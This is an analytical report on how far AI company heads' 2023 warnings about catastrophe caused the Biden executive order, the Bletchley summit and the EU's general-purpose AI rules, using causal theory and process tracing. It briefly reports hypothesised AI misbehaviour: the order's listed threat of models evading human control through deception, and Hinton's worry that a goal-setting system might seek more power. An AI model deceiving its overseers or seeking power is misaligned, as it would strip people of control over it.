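# How far AI executives' warnings caused the government response to AI in 2023 and 2024

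## The warnings, the policies and the other possible causes

In 2023 the heads of three leading artificial intelligence companies warned that the technology they were building could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. The three were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. By the end of the year, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Negotiators in Brussels had also agreed European Union rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into many products. It is hard to establish how much the warnings had to do with these policies. ChatGPT suddenly became popular in the same months, famous scientists gave their own warnings and advocacy groups ran campaigns. Officials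 in Washington, London and Brussels had also already begun work on AI policy.

In this report, an executive warning is a public or private statement by the head of an AI company that AI may cause catastrophic harm. The term doesn't cover lobbying over the wording of a rule, although the same person may do both in the same week.

### From ChatGPT to the voluntary commitments

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and anyone with a web browser could try it. The chatbot ran on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and then produces new text. In March 2023 the company released GPT-4, a stronger model.

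OpenAI had existed since 2015, and Altman had run the start-up accelerator Y Combinator for much of that time. Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with another of its research groups to form Google DeepMind. All three companies were building what policymakers came to call frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

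The first big public appeal of 2023 came from outside these companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), widely known as the pause letter. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, an auditing system, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They complained of "an out-of-control race" between labs and objected to leaving decisions about AI development to "unelected tech leaders".

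The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but it reached the news a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures. The institute's own count eventually passed 31,800. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who announced his own AI company that July. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. The letter nevertheless cited OpenAI's statement that independent review before training new systems might become important "at some point", and argued that this point had already come.

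On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. His research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. In a post that appears in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wrote that he had left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on Google. In an interview for the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that chatbots might soon become more intelligent than people and that a system able to set its own sub-goals might decide it needed more power. He did not want development to stop, because he expected more benefit than harm in the shorter term and thought an American pause would give China a lead.

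Three days later, on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met four chief executives at the White House, and Biden stopped by. According to the White House (2023), the four were Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent, Alphabet. Hassabis, whose company belongs to Alphabet, was not among them. The officials pressed the companies on the safety of their products.

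Altman testified under oath before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May. In his opening remarks he suggested that the government might combine "licensing and testing requirements" for AI models above a certain threshold of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who sat beside him, asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than regulation of the technology itself. The third witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release.

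*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records a roundabout exchange about catastrophe. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out a line from Altman's blog, published in 2015, that described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs, mostly with optimism, and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not told them his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He did not mention extinction in that answer or say how the harm would happen. Blumenthal thanked him and Montgomery for coming and for having also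 met senators privately.

On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met all three executives at Downing Street. Their joint statement, published by the UK Government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed the risks they discussed, ending with "existential threats". On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety in the autumn.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May, between the Downing Street meeting and that announcement. It was the shortest and most quoted of the year's warnings. The one-sentence statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it proposed no policy. The centre wanted a text short enough that people with different views on remedies could sign it together, and it confirmed signatures by email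 or personal contact.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, and so did many academics. It takes some care to tell the two groups apart, because the list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists", together with Hinton and Bengio, and Altman under "Other Notable Figures". Sorting the names by employer gives a clearer picture:

- **Academics.** Hinton, by then an emeritus professor at Toronto; Bengio at Montreal; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song at Berkeley; Andrew Barto at Massachusetts; Martin Hellman at Stanford; and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing, among many more.
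- **Heads of AI companies.** Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, with Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI.
- **Company staff below the top.** Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg of Google DeepMind; and Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

A few signatories, such as David Silver, who listed both Google DeepMind and University College London, worked for both a company and a university. Others, such as Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu, came from neither AI companies nor universities. Nadella and Pichai, who had been at the White House four weeks before, did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader of Meta, the owner of Facebook, signed either.

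On 21 July the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made voluntary commitments on AI safety. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) summarised the terms, which included testing the security of systems before release, sharing information about managing risks and investing in cybersecurity. No law obliged the companies to keep these promises. Eight more companies joined on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action" and said that an executive order was in preparation.

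### The three policies and their fate

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covers a great deal besides catastrophe, including civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI. The part closest to the executives' warnings concerns "dual-use foundation models". The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines these as large models with broad uses that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of the threat: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the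 learned numbers that make a model what it is) and the results of their safety tests. Until officials settled on a better definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models that learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order did not create the kind of licence Altman had suggested to the Senate, and it gave officials no general power to stop a release.

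President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the White House's notice to Congress, *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of its tasks are similar to those in Biden's order. The newer scheme is voluntary and mainly concerns cybersecurity. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) allows developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing.

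At the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They undertook to identify shared AI safety risks and to build their own policies around those risks, with particular attention to frontier models. The declaration is not legally binding. The countries also agreed to support an international assessment of frontier AI research, which became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio. Britain turned its existing AI taskforce into an AI Safety Institute to test new models. Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) welcomed the institute, whose staff were already testing the company's models privately. The report and the institute both continue in late 2026, although the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Further summits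 followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Geneva is to host the next in 2027.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models are part of the AI Act, a broader law that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, first drafted in 2021. Negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023. Under the final text, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers whose models carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, must also test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. *High Anx-AI-ety*,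 a review of 2023 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions only a duty on developers to disclose information to regulators. The Act entered into force in August 2024, the duties began to apply a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The EU rules are the only one of the three policies that still binds companies by law.

### Other possible causes

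Accounts of the period repeatedly mention four possible causes of government action in 2023 other than the executives' warnings.

Another possible cause of the government response is ChatGPT's visibility. Politicians could try the product themselves, and Senator Josh Hawley remarked at Altman's hearing that "a year ago we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology had not yet burst into public consciousness. Academic warnings may also have contributed, since Hinton, Bengio and others spoke with scientific authority and did not run the companies. Advocacy groups may have played a part too. They organised both the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk, and *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the latter, expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people in politics can discuss without embarrassment. Finally,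 some policy work had begun before ChatGPT's release. The Biden administration had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, the US standards agency NIST was already well into its AI Risk Management Framework, and the EU had its draft law.

Some events fit several of these descriptions. The Statement on AI Risk was an executive warning, an academic warning and the work of an advocacy group. Its audience was already curious about AI because of ChatGPT.

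### Why the answer matters

People in and around AI companies still have to decide whether warnings of this kind do any good. A public warning from the head of a company can alarm customers and investors. It also invites the suspicion that the speaker is advertising the product's power or hoping for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. *High Anx-AI-ety* raises the second suspicion, arguing that fear of remote catastrophes could produce rules that hamper open-source developers and protect established firms. An executive who believes in the danger has a strong reason to accept these risks if the warnings of 2023 brought governments to act when they otherwise would not have. If governments would have done much the same anyway, that reason is weaker, and a campaigner with limited time might do better to help officials draft rules, or to support scientists with no company to defend, than to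 seek chief executives' signatures.

Whether the warnings caused the government response also affects how much it matters when executives change their positions. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. It found that after ChatGPT's release their positions moved further apart, while confidence in technology as the answer to social problems generally rose. The study makes no claim about how such language affects society, on the ground that those effects are notoriously hard to establish. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, his first appearance before Congress since the 2023 hearing. Fortune (2025) reported that this time he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not leave American AI efforts "slowed down". If his earlier testimony had helped to bring about regulation, those who want more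 of it lost a useful witness that day. Otherwise they lost little, and would be wrong to build their plans around winning him back.

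## What it would mean for the warnings to have caused the policies

The claim that the warnings caused the government response could mean that Britain would never have held its summit if Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had kept quiet. It could also mean that without the warnings the summit would have come a year later, or that the delegates would have talked less about extinction. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation for philosophers to find, since events can depend on one another in many ways. People who disagree about the influence of the warnings therefore have to say which kind of dependence they mean.

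### Warnings rather than what?

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer holds that a causal claim has four parts, although people usually mention only two. The full claim is that c rather than c* causes e rather than e*, where the starred letters stand for the alternatives the speaker has in mind. The test is whether e* would have happened if c* had. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, explain this with Schaffer's example of a lifeguard who naps on duty while a boy drowns. The nap caused the death if the alternative was paying attention, but not if it was wandering off for a cigarette, because then the boy would have drowned anyway.

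Altman's appearance before the Senate can be compared with several alternatives. He might have stayed away, talked only about jobs and fraud, or assured the senators that his company had everything under control. An effect is easiest to find when the comparison is with reassurance. If three company heads had jointly dismissed the danger, ministers might well have decided against holding a summit about it, even if silence from all three would have made no difference. The fairest comparison for judging influence is one in which the executives say nothing about catastrophe but otherwise act as they did, running their companies, attending meetings at the White House and discussing nearer harms.

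The policies also have contrasts. For Biden's order, these include no order at all, the same order signed in 2024, and an October 2023 order without the duty to report on large models. A cause affects a policy's occurrence if it made the policy happen at all, its timing if it made the policy happen sooner or later, and its content if it changed the policy's text or agenda.

### What the executives did

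Public statements such as Altman's testimony reach people who weren't present. They can make it embarrassing for a government to do nothing, so they can affect whether and when it adopts a policy. They are less likely to affect the policy's details unless the speaker proposes something. Even then, the government may not adopt the proposal. Biden's order, for example, did not include the licensing Altman had proposed.

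Private briefings, like the one at Downing Street on 24 May, reach few people and leave few records. In them, officials can ask follow-up questions, and executives can describe unpublished models and test results. A briefing could therefore change what officials worry about, and so the content of a policy, without changing public opinion.

The effect of executives' signatures is harder to isolate when academics signed too. For the Statement on AI Risk, we would need to know what would have happened if the same sentence had been published on the same day with Hinton, Bengio and the other academics but no company heads. Readers could suspect the executives of advertising and the academics of not knowing what the companies were building. Signing together may have eased both suspicions, so part of the statement's effect may belong to neither group alone. A single sentence without a proposal could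 hardly have supplied the details of a policy, though it may have affected how much attention a policy gave to extinction.

People can easily mistake the effects of lobbying over a law's wording for those of an executive's warning. Lobbyists usually need a draft to work from, so they mostly affect what a law says, although they can also delay or kill it. If a company persuades negotiators to move a threshold, that is evidence of its access and good lawyers, not of anyone believing its chief executive's talk of catastrophe. Lobbying can even work against the warnings, as when a chief executive calls for regulation in a speech while the company's staff ask for lighter duties.

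### Whether, when and how

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard modern account of causes as things that make a difference. In *Causation* (1973), he argued that if two events both happened, one depends on the other if it would not have happened without it. A claim about what would have happened without the supposed cause is called a counterfactual. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), Lewis argued that an effect can also depend on a cause for when and how it happens. One of his examples is the hanging of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly, which caused his death even though he would have died eventually without it. Governments were likely to regulate AI eventually too, so a critic may be right that regulation "would have happened anyway", but the warnings could still have caused it by affecting when and how it happened.

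The wider definition counts too many things as causes, as Lewis saw. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects the time of death, yet few people would call the dinner a cause of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a similar case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. According to Bennett, people would ordinarily say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. The same distinction suits policies. If a warning merely moved the summit from the spring of 2024 to November 2023, it caused the early date but not the summit. If it changed one adjective in the Bletchley Declaration, its effect on the content was too small to be worth arguing about.

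An invented history of the summit shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that civil servants had already decided to hold an international meeting about AI and trade in the spring of 2024. Altman's Senate testimony leads the news in London, and Sunak's staff respond by bringing the meeting forward to the autumn of 2023. Executives then describe at Downing Street what their models can do in biology, so officials add biological weapons to the agenda. The Statement on AI Risk persuades ministers to drop the sessions on trade. Company lawyers later persuade officials to leave a sentence out of the final declaration. In this history, the summit would have taken place without any executive's warning. Altman's testimony changed its timing, while the private briefing and the Statement on AI Risk changed different parts of its content. The lawyers also changed its content, but they did so by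 lobbying.

### How ChatGPT, the warnings and the policies could be connected

Suppose that ChatGPT alarmed governments and also prompted the executives to speak, but that governments ignored what the executives said. ChatGPT would then be a common cause of the warnings and the policies, and the warnings would not have caused the policies. Similarly, falling air pressure is a common cause of a low barometer reading and a storm. The reading comes first, and people use it to forecast the storm, but it does not cause the storm. The warnings came shortly before the policies in 2023, and that timing fits a common cause as well as it fits real influence.

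To separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, we have to imagine a world with ChatGPT but without the warnings. In Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the past normally stays as it was until just before the supposed cause. This rules out the argument that without the warnings there would have been no ChatGPT, and therefore no policy.

In mediation, one cause works through another. Here, ChatGPT would have made the executives famous, their fame would have led to the warnings, and the warnings would have led to the policies. Altman might never have had such an attentive Senate audience without a product the senators had heard of. If this is what happened, crediting ChatGPT takes no credit away from the warnings, because Lewis counts every event in such a chain as a cause of the last one. ChatGPT probably also affected the policies directly, in which case its total effect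 would include both that direct effect and the effect of the warnings.

Lewis's rule about chains has some odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking allowed the hiker to keep walking, so by the rule the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. Similarly, a warning about extinction might annoy critics who care more about discrimination, and the critics might then persuade officials to write more about discrimination. By the rule, the warning would be a cause of those passages, though not in the way the executives intended.

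Joint causes produce their effect only together. Mackie (1965) gives the classic account in *Causes and Conditions*, using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not enough by itself, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and no well-placed sprinkler. Nor was it necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. But it was an essential part of a set of conditions that together were enough. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

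In his notation, the fire P happens if and only if (AX or Y). A is the short circuit, X is whatever else the short circuit needed, and Y covers all the other complete ways of starting a fire. For the Bletchley summit, A could be the warnings. X might include a public that had just discovered ChatGPT, a prime minister who wanted a role for Britain and no larger crisis that month. Y might include a campaign by academics alone. On Mackie's analysis, a person who says that A caused P is usually making four claims:

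- A is at least an INUS condition of P.
- A happened.
- The other conditions in X were present.
- No complete alternative in Y was present without A.

For 2023, the hardest step is ruling out another explanation that fully accounts for the policies, because academics, campaigners and officials were active at the same time as the executives.

Mackie also noticed that a causal question has a background, which he called the causal field. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer when he had not had it before, but it cannot explain why he fell ill when other exposed men did not. Likewise, the release of ChatGPT may explain why governments acted in 2023 and not in 2021, but it cannot by itself explain why Britain called a summit when other countries with the same access to ChatGPT did not. Some of the disagreement about the causes of the response may come from people answering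 different questions.

Overdetermination occurs when several causes are present and each would have been enough alone. In Mackie's example, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws in a burning cigarette. A political example would be if warnings from executives and academics both reached Downing Street and persuaded the prime minister, and each set of warnings would have persuaded him without the other.

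A pair of equations makes the difference from joint causes exact. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a forest fire with variables that equal 1 if something happens and 0 if it does not. With W for the warnings, C for some other cause and P for the policy, his equations become:

- P = min(W, C) if the policy needs both causes.
- P = max(W, C) if either cause is enough.

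When W and C both equal 1, P equals 1 under either equation. An observer who sees both causes followed by the policy therefore can't tell which equation is true.

In preemption, unlike overdetermination, only one cause produces the effect, but another would have produced it if the first had not. Mackie discusses two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent other gang members if they had not committed the crime. Smith and Jones still caused the crime, even though it would have happened without them. Perhaps the executives persuaded Sunak in May, and a group of scientists would otherwise have persuaded him in July. In that case, the warnings caused his decision to hold a summit, even though he would have made the same decision later without them.

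### Why "no warning, no policy" is the wrong test

The obvious test of whether the warnings caused a policy is to ask whether it would have happened without them. This works well for joint causes. It also gives the right answer for a common cause, where the policy would have happened anyway and the warnings didn't cause it. But it gives the wrong answer under preemption, where the policy would also have happened anyway but the warnings did cause it. Under overdetermination, the executives and the academics were each enough to produce the policy, so it would have happened without either group. The test then implies that neither group caused the policy, and that nothing else did either.

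One can repair the test by controlling what the other possible cause does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator. A fires, and B lowers his gun when he sees her do so. If A had not fired, B would have, and the dictator would have died anyway. This is a case of preemption. But B did not in fact fire, and if one holds that fixed and removes A's shot, the dictator lives, so A's shot was the cause. The same method handles overdetermination, in which both assassins fire and both bullets hit, but there one has to suppose, falsely, that B did not fire before the death depends on A's shot.

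To apply the repaired test to the summit, we suppose that academics and campaigners kept quiet, then compare a world where the executives warned with one where they did not. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) reviews recent definitions of a cause, some of which, in the spirit of Mackie, treat a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. The warnings can pass the repaired test even if their absence would have changed nothing in 2023. That may be enough for a historian to call them a cause, but it does not settle whether speaking again would change anything, which an executive deciding whether to do so needs to know.

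Philosophers disagree about whether to call an event a cause when another event would have been enough to produce the same outcome, a situation known as overdetermination. Mackie thought that ordinary language gives no clear answer and that people are free to choose a rule. Lewis left such cases out because he had no firm opinion about them. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) concludes that two leading formal theories violate a principle he argues they should satisfy. Historical evidence can establish that the warnings and something else were each sufficient to produce a policy, but whether the warnings "really" caused it then depends on how one chooses to use the word "cause".

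Halpern and the computer scientist Hana Chockler define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, every voter counts as a cause, but five others would have to change sides before any single vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. If executives, academics and campaigners had each been enough to bring about the summit, the executives' responsibility would be 1/3. This number depends on how many substitutes there were and doesn't measure how hard each group pushed.

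Two causes that look equal may also be unequal. In an example that Lewis borrows, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. The soldiers always obey the senior officer, so the major's order caused them to advance. If the major had shouted something else, they would have done something else, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Officials in 2023 heard similar things from executives and academics, so the most informative evidence should come from points on which the two groups asked for different things.

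People also tend to give causal credit to whatever is unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people's judgements about causes varied with context. One of its examples is a gardener and a queen who both fail to water someone's flowers. The flowers would have lived if either had watered them, but most people blame only the gardener, who was supposed to do it. A company head who warns the public about his own industry is stranger and more memorable than a committee of officials that has been drafting a framework for two years, so an account of 2023 from memory is likely to give the executives more credit, even if the policy depended equally on both.

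### An invented example with numbers

Political causes rarely guarantee their effects. Lewis allowed for this in later work by saying that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have had a much lower chance of happening without the cause. The table below applies this idea to a British summit on AI safety. All the numbers are invented and show only how the arithmetic works.

| Invented chance of a summit within a year | Executives silent | Executives warn |
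|---|---:|---:|
| World without ChatGPT | 2% | 6% |
| World with ChatGPT | 20% | 60% |

The warnings raise the chance of a summit by 40 percentage points in the world with ChatGPT, but by only 4 points in the world without it, because few ministers there have any reason to listen. ChatGPT raises the chance by 54 points if the executives warn and by 18 if they are silent. The two causes interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on whether the other is present.

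Together, the warnings and ChatGPT raise the chance from 2% to 60%, or by 58 points, but their separate contributions do not add up to 58. When the other cause is already present, the warnings add 40 points and ChatGPT adds 54, for a total of 94. When the other is absent, they add 4 and 18, for a total of 22. The remaining 36 points appear only when both causes are present. Giving half of the 36 to each would bring the total to 58, with 22 points for the warnings and 36 for ChatGPT, but this equal split is a convention that no fact about 2023 makes correct.

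Causes that can replace each other produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the other cause is warnings from academics, and the chance of the policy is 2% if neither group warns, 50% if only one does and 60% if both do. Each group then adds 48 percentage points by itself but only 10 if the other has already spoken. Adding the two groups' contributions gives 96 points by the first measure and 20 by the second, although the total increase is still 58. A supporter who credits the executives' warnings with 48 points and a sceptic who credits them with 10 would both be telling the truth.

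These chances apply before anyone knows whether a summit will happen. Once one has taken place, people want to know whether it depended on the warnings. In 100 imagined versions of the year with ChatGPT and the warnings, 60 have a summit. Without the warnings, 20 would have had one. If the warnings never prevent a summit, 40 of the 60 depended on them, or two in three. With academics as the other cause, only 10 of the 60 depended on the executives, or one in six. The chance of a summit is 60% in both cases, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth from the fact that Bletchley took place.

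The table covers only one year. Over five years, the chance of a summit might be 85% without the warnings and 90% with them. Most of what looked like an effect on whether a summit happened would then be an effect on when it happened. Comparing 2021 with 2023 would not isolate the effect of the warnings either, because both ChatGPT and the warnings arrived in between. In the first example, this comparison would show a rise of 58 points, and someone who ignored ChatGPT would overestimate the effect of the warnings by 18 points.

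### Kingdon's policy windows

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory of how governments come to act. It suits the events of 2023 because, under this theory, a warning can matter without being enough on its own to make a government act. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an explanation of policymaking under ambiguity, when there is more than one way to think about the same problem.

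Kingdon divided political activity into three "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem the government should deal with. In the policy stream, officials and specialists work out proposals. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and the wishes of those in office. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to an earlier "garbage can" theory of organisations, which describes "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". So a proposal may be older than the problem it is eventually paired with.

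Change becomes likely when the streams meet in a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe this window as a time when people pay close attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Attention moves on quickly, so specialists may need to have a solution ready before anyone asks for it. Most windows close without any change. A policy entrepreneur is someone who tries to use the window by attaching a favoured proposal to the current problem.

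Executives' warnings could have contributed to such a process in several ways. The Statement on AI Risk belongs to the problem stream, since it only named a danger. Altman acted more like a policy entrepreneur when he testified, because he told the senators about a danger and recommended licensing in the same hearing. The proposals that governments adopted may have come from other people, including officials who had been working on AI before ChatGPT. Under Kingdon's theory, the warnings would then be much like the short circuit in Mackie's example, one necessary part of a combination that was enough to produce the policies.

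Kingdon developed the theory mainly to explain how subjects reach a government's agenda, and Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, count its application to later stages of policymaking among the advances of the past decade. It is therefore more useful for explaining whether and when governments responded than for explaining the wording of a reporting duty. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, objects that the theory's idea of ambiguity is too narrow and leaves out situations in which people lack knowledge. This gap is serious for AI because ministers in 2023 had to choose between ways of describing the problem without knowing what the next models would be able to do. An executive with unpublished test results could have influenced them by supplying information as well as by changing how they saw the problem.

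A more general objection is that the theory is hard to refute, because one can say the window was open if a government acts after a warning, and that it was closed or the streams were not ready if the government does nothing. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, regards the theory's flexible concepts as both the reason for its popularity and its weakness, and finds that most scholars apply it superficially. An account of 2023 would not explain why governments adopted the policies if its only evidence of an open window were that policies followed.

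The theory works better as a claim about probabilities, which is how Hemesath states its core assumption: change is more probable when a workable proposal meets a recognised problem or favourable politics in an open window. Evidence can count against this claim if the researcher decides what counts as an open window before checking whether a policy followed. Press coverage, parliamentary questions and the dates of existing drafts could serve as signs. The researcher would also have to include governments that heard the same warnings and did nothing. If governments with a ready proposal and an attentive public acted no more often than the rest, that would be evidence against the theory. This comparison still could not show whether the warnings opened the window in any one country. That would require evidence from inside that government about who persuaded whom, and when.

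## How process tracing and officials' testimony can test the claim

Researchers usually use process tracing to look for evidence of who persuaded whom. They study a single case closely, checking documents, meetings and the order of events for the traces that each rival explanation should have left. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, likens this to detective work, with hypotheses as suspects and evidence as clues.

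Collier advises researchers to describe events through "good snapshots at a series of specific moments" before they try to explain a change. For the Bletchley summit, researchers would need to find out what British officials were planning before the pause letter, just before and just after the Downing Street meeting of 24 May 2023, and on 7 June, when Sunak announced the summit. Without the earlier snapshots, nobody can tell whether the meeting changed the plan or only came before the announcement.

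The researcher also needs specific rival explanations. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, warn against comparing an explanation simply with its denial, because an explanation can be false in countless ways. In their example, detectives find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is weak evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger. Similarly, "the warnings caused the summit" should be tested against a rival such as "officials had been planning a summit since the winter" or "scientists persuaded the prime minister".

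Several causes may have worked together. Fairfield and Charman suggest stating each combination as a separate hypothesis, for example "mainly the warnings", "both, but mostly the warnings" and "both about equally". They admit that it is hard to draw clear lines between such hypotheses. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier says that rival explanations need not exclude one another, a point he credits to the political scientist Sherry Zaks.

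### The four tests

Collier describes four tests that build on the work of two other political scientists, Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether failing one rules an explanation out and whether passing one confirms it. He illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which Holmes investigates the disappearance of a racehorse and the death of its trainer, John Straker.

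A straw-in-the-wind test gives only a hint. Straker had a bill for an expensive dress that his wife knew nothing about, which suggests but doesn't prove that he had a financial motive for losing the race on purpose. If the executives' warnings caused a policy, we would expect ministers to have mentioned extinction more often in the weeks after the Statement on AI Risk than before it. Finding this pattern would make the claim slightly more plausible and its rivals slightly less so, and not finding it would do the reverse. The hint is weak because academics signed the same statement, but Collier notes that several such hints pointing the same way can add up to important evidence.

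An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain in contention, but passing doesn't confirm it. One of Sherlock Holmes's suspects, Fitzroy Simpson, carried a possible murder weapon, which kept him under suspicion but didn't prove he was the murderer. The claim about the warnings passes only if whoever decided on the policy heard a warning, directly or through advisers, before deciding. Suppose a dated minute showed that Sunak had approved a summit in February 2023, before any executive's warning had reached him or his staff. The warnings could not then have caused the decision to hold it, although they might still have changed its date or agenda. If the warning did come first, rival explanations become somewhat less plausible, but none is ruled out. The test is hard to apply because private warnings leave few records and Altman had written about the danger as early as 2015. A researcher has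 to find out when officials first took in the message, which may have been long before it made headlines.

Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation and substantially weakens its rivals, while failing it weakens the explanation only somewhat. In the story, a maid carried drugged curry to the stable from Straker's own household, so the plot must have started there. The equivalent for the summit would be a briefing note, written shortly before the decision, in which an adviser recommended a summit because of what the executives had told the prime minister. The warnings could have caused the summit without any such note, since advisers often make their case in conversation. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, cautions that researchers who apply process tracing too strictly may treat a lack of proof of influence as proof that there was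 none, especially when lobbying took place in private.

A doubly decisive test confirms an explanation and eliminates its rivals if the explanation passes, and eliminates the explanation if it fails. For the summit, such a test would require complete minutes of the discussions in which ministers decided to hold it. If the warnings caused the decision, the minutes should show that ministers turned down a summit when officials and scientists proposed it, then agreed to one because of what the executives told them. If complete minutes record only other reasons, the claim is false. Collier reports Bennett's view that single tests of this strength are rare in social science, though several weaker tests together can sometimes achieve the same result.

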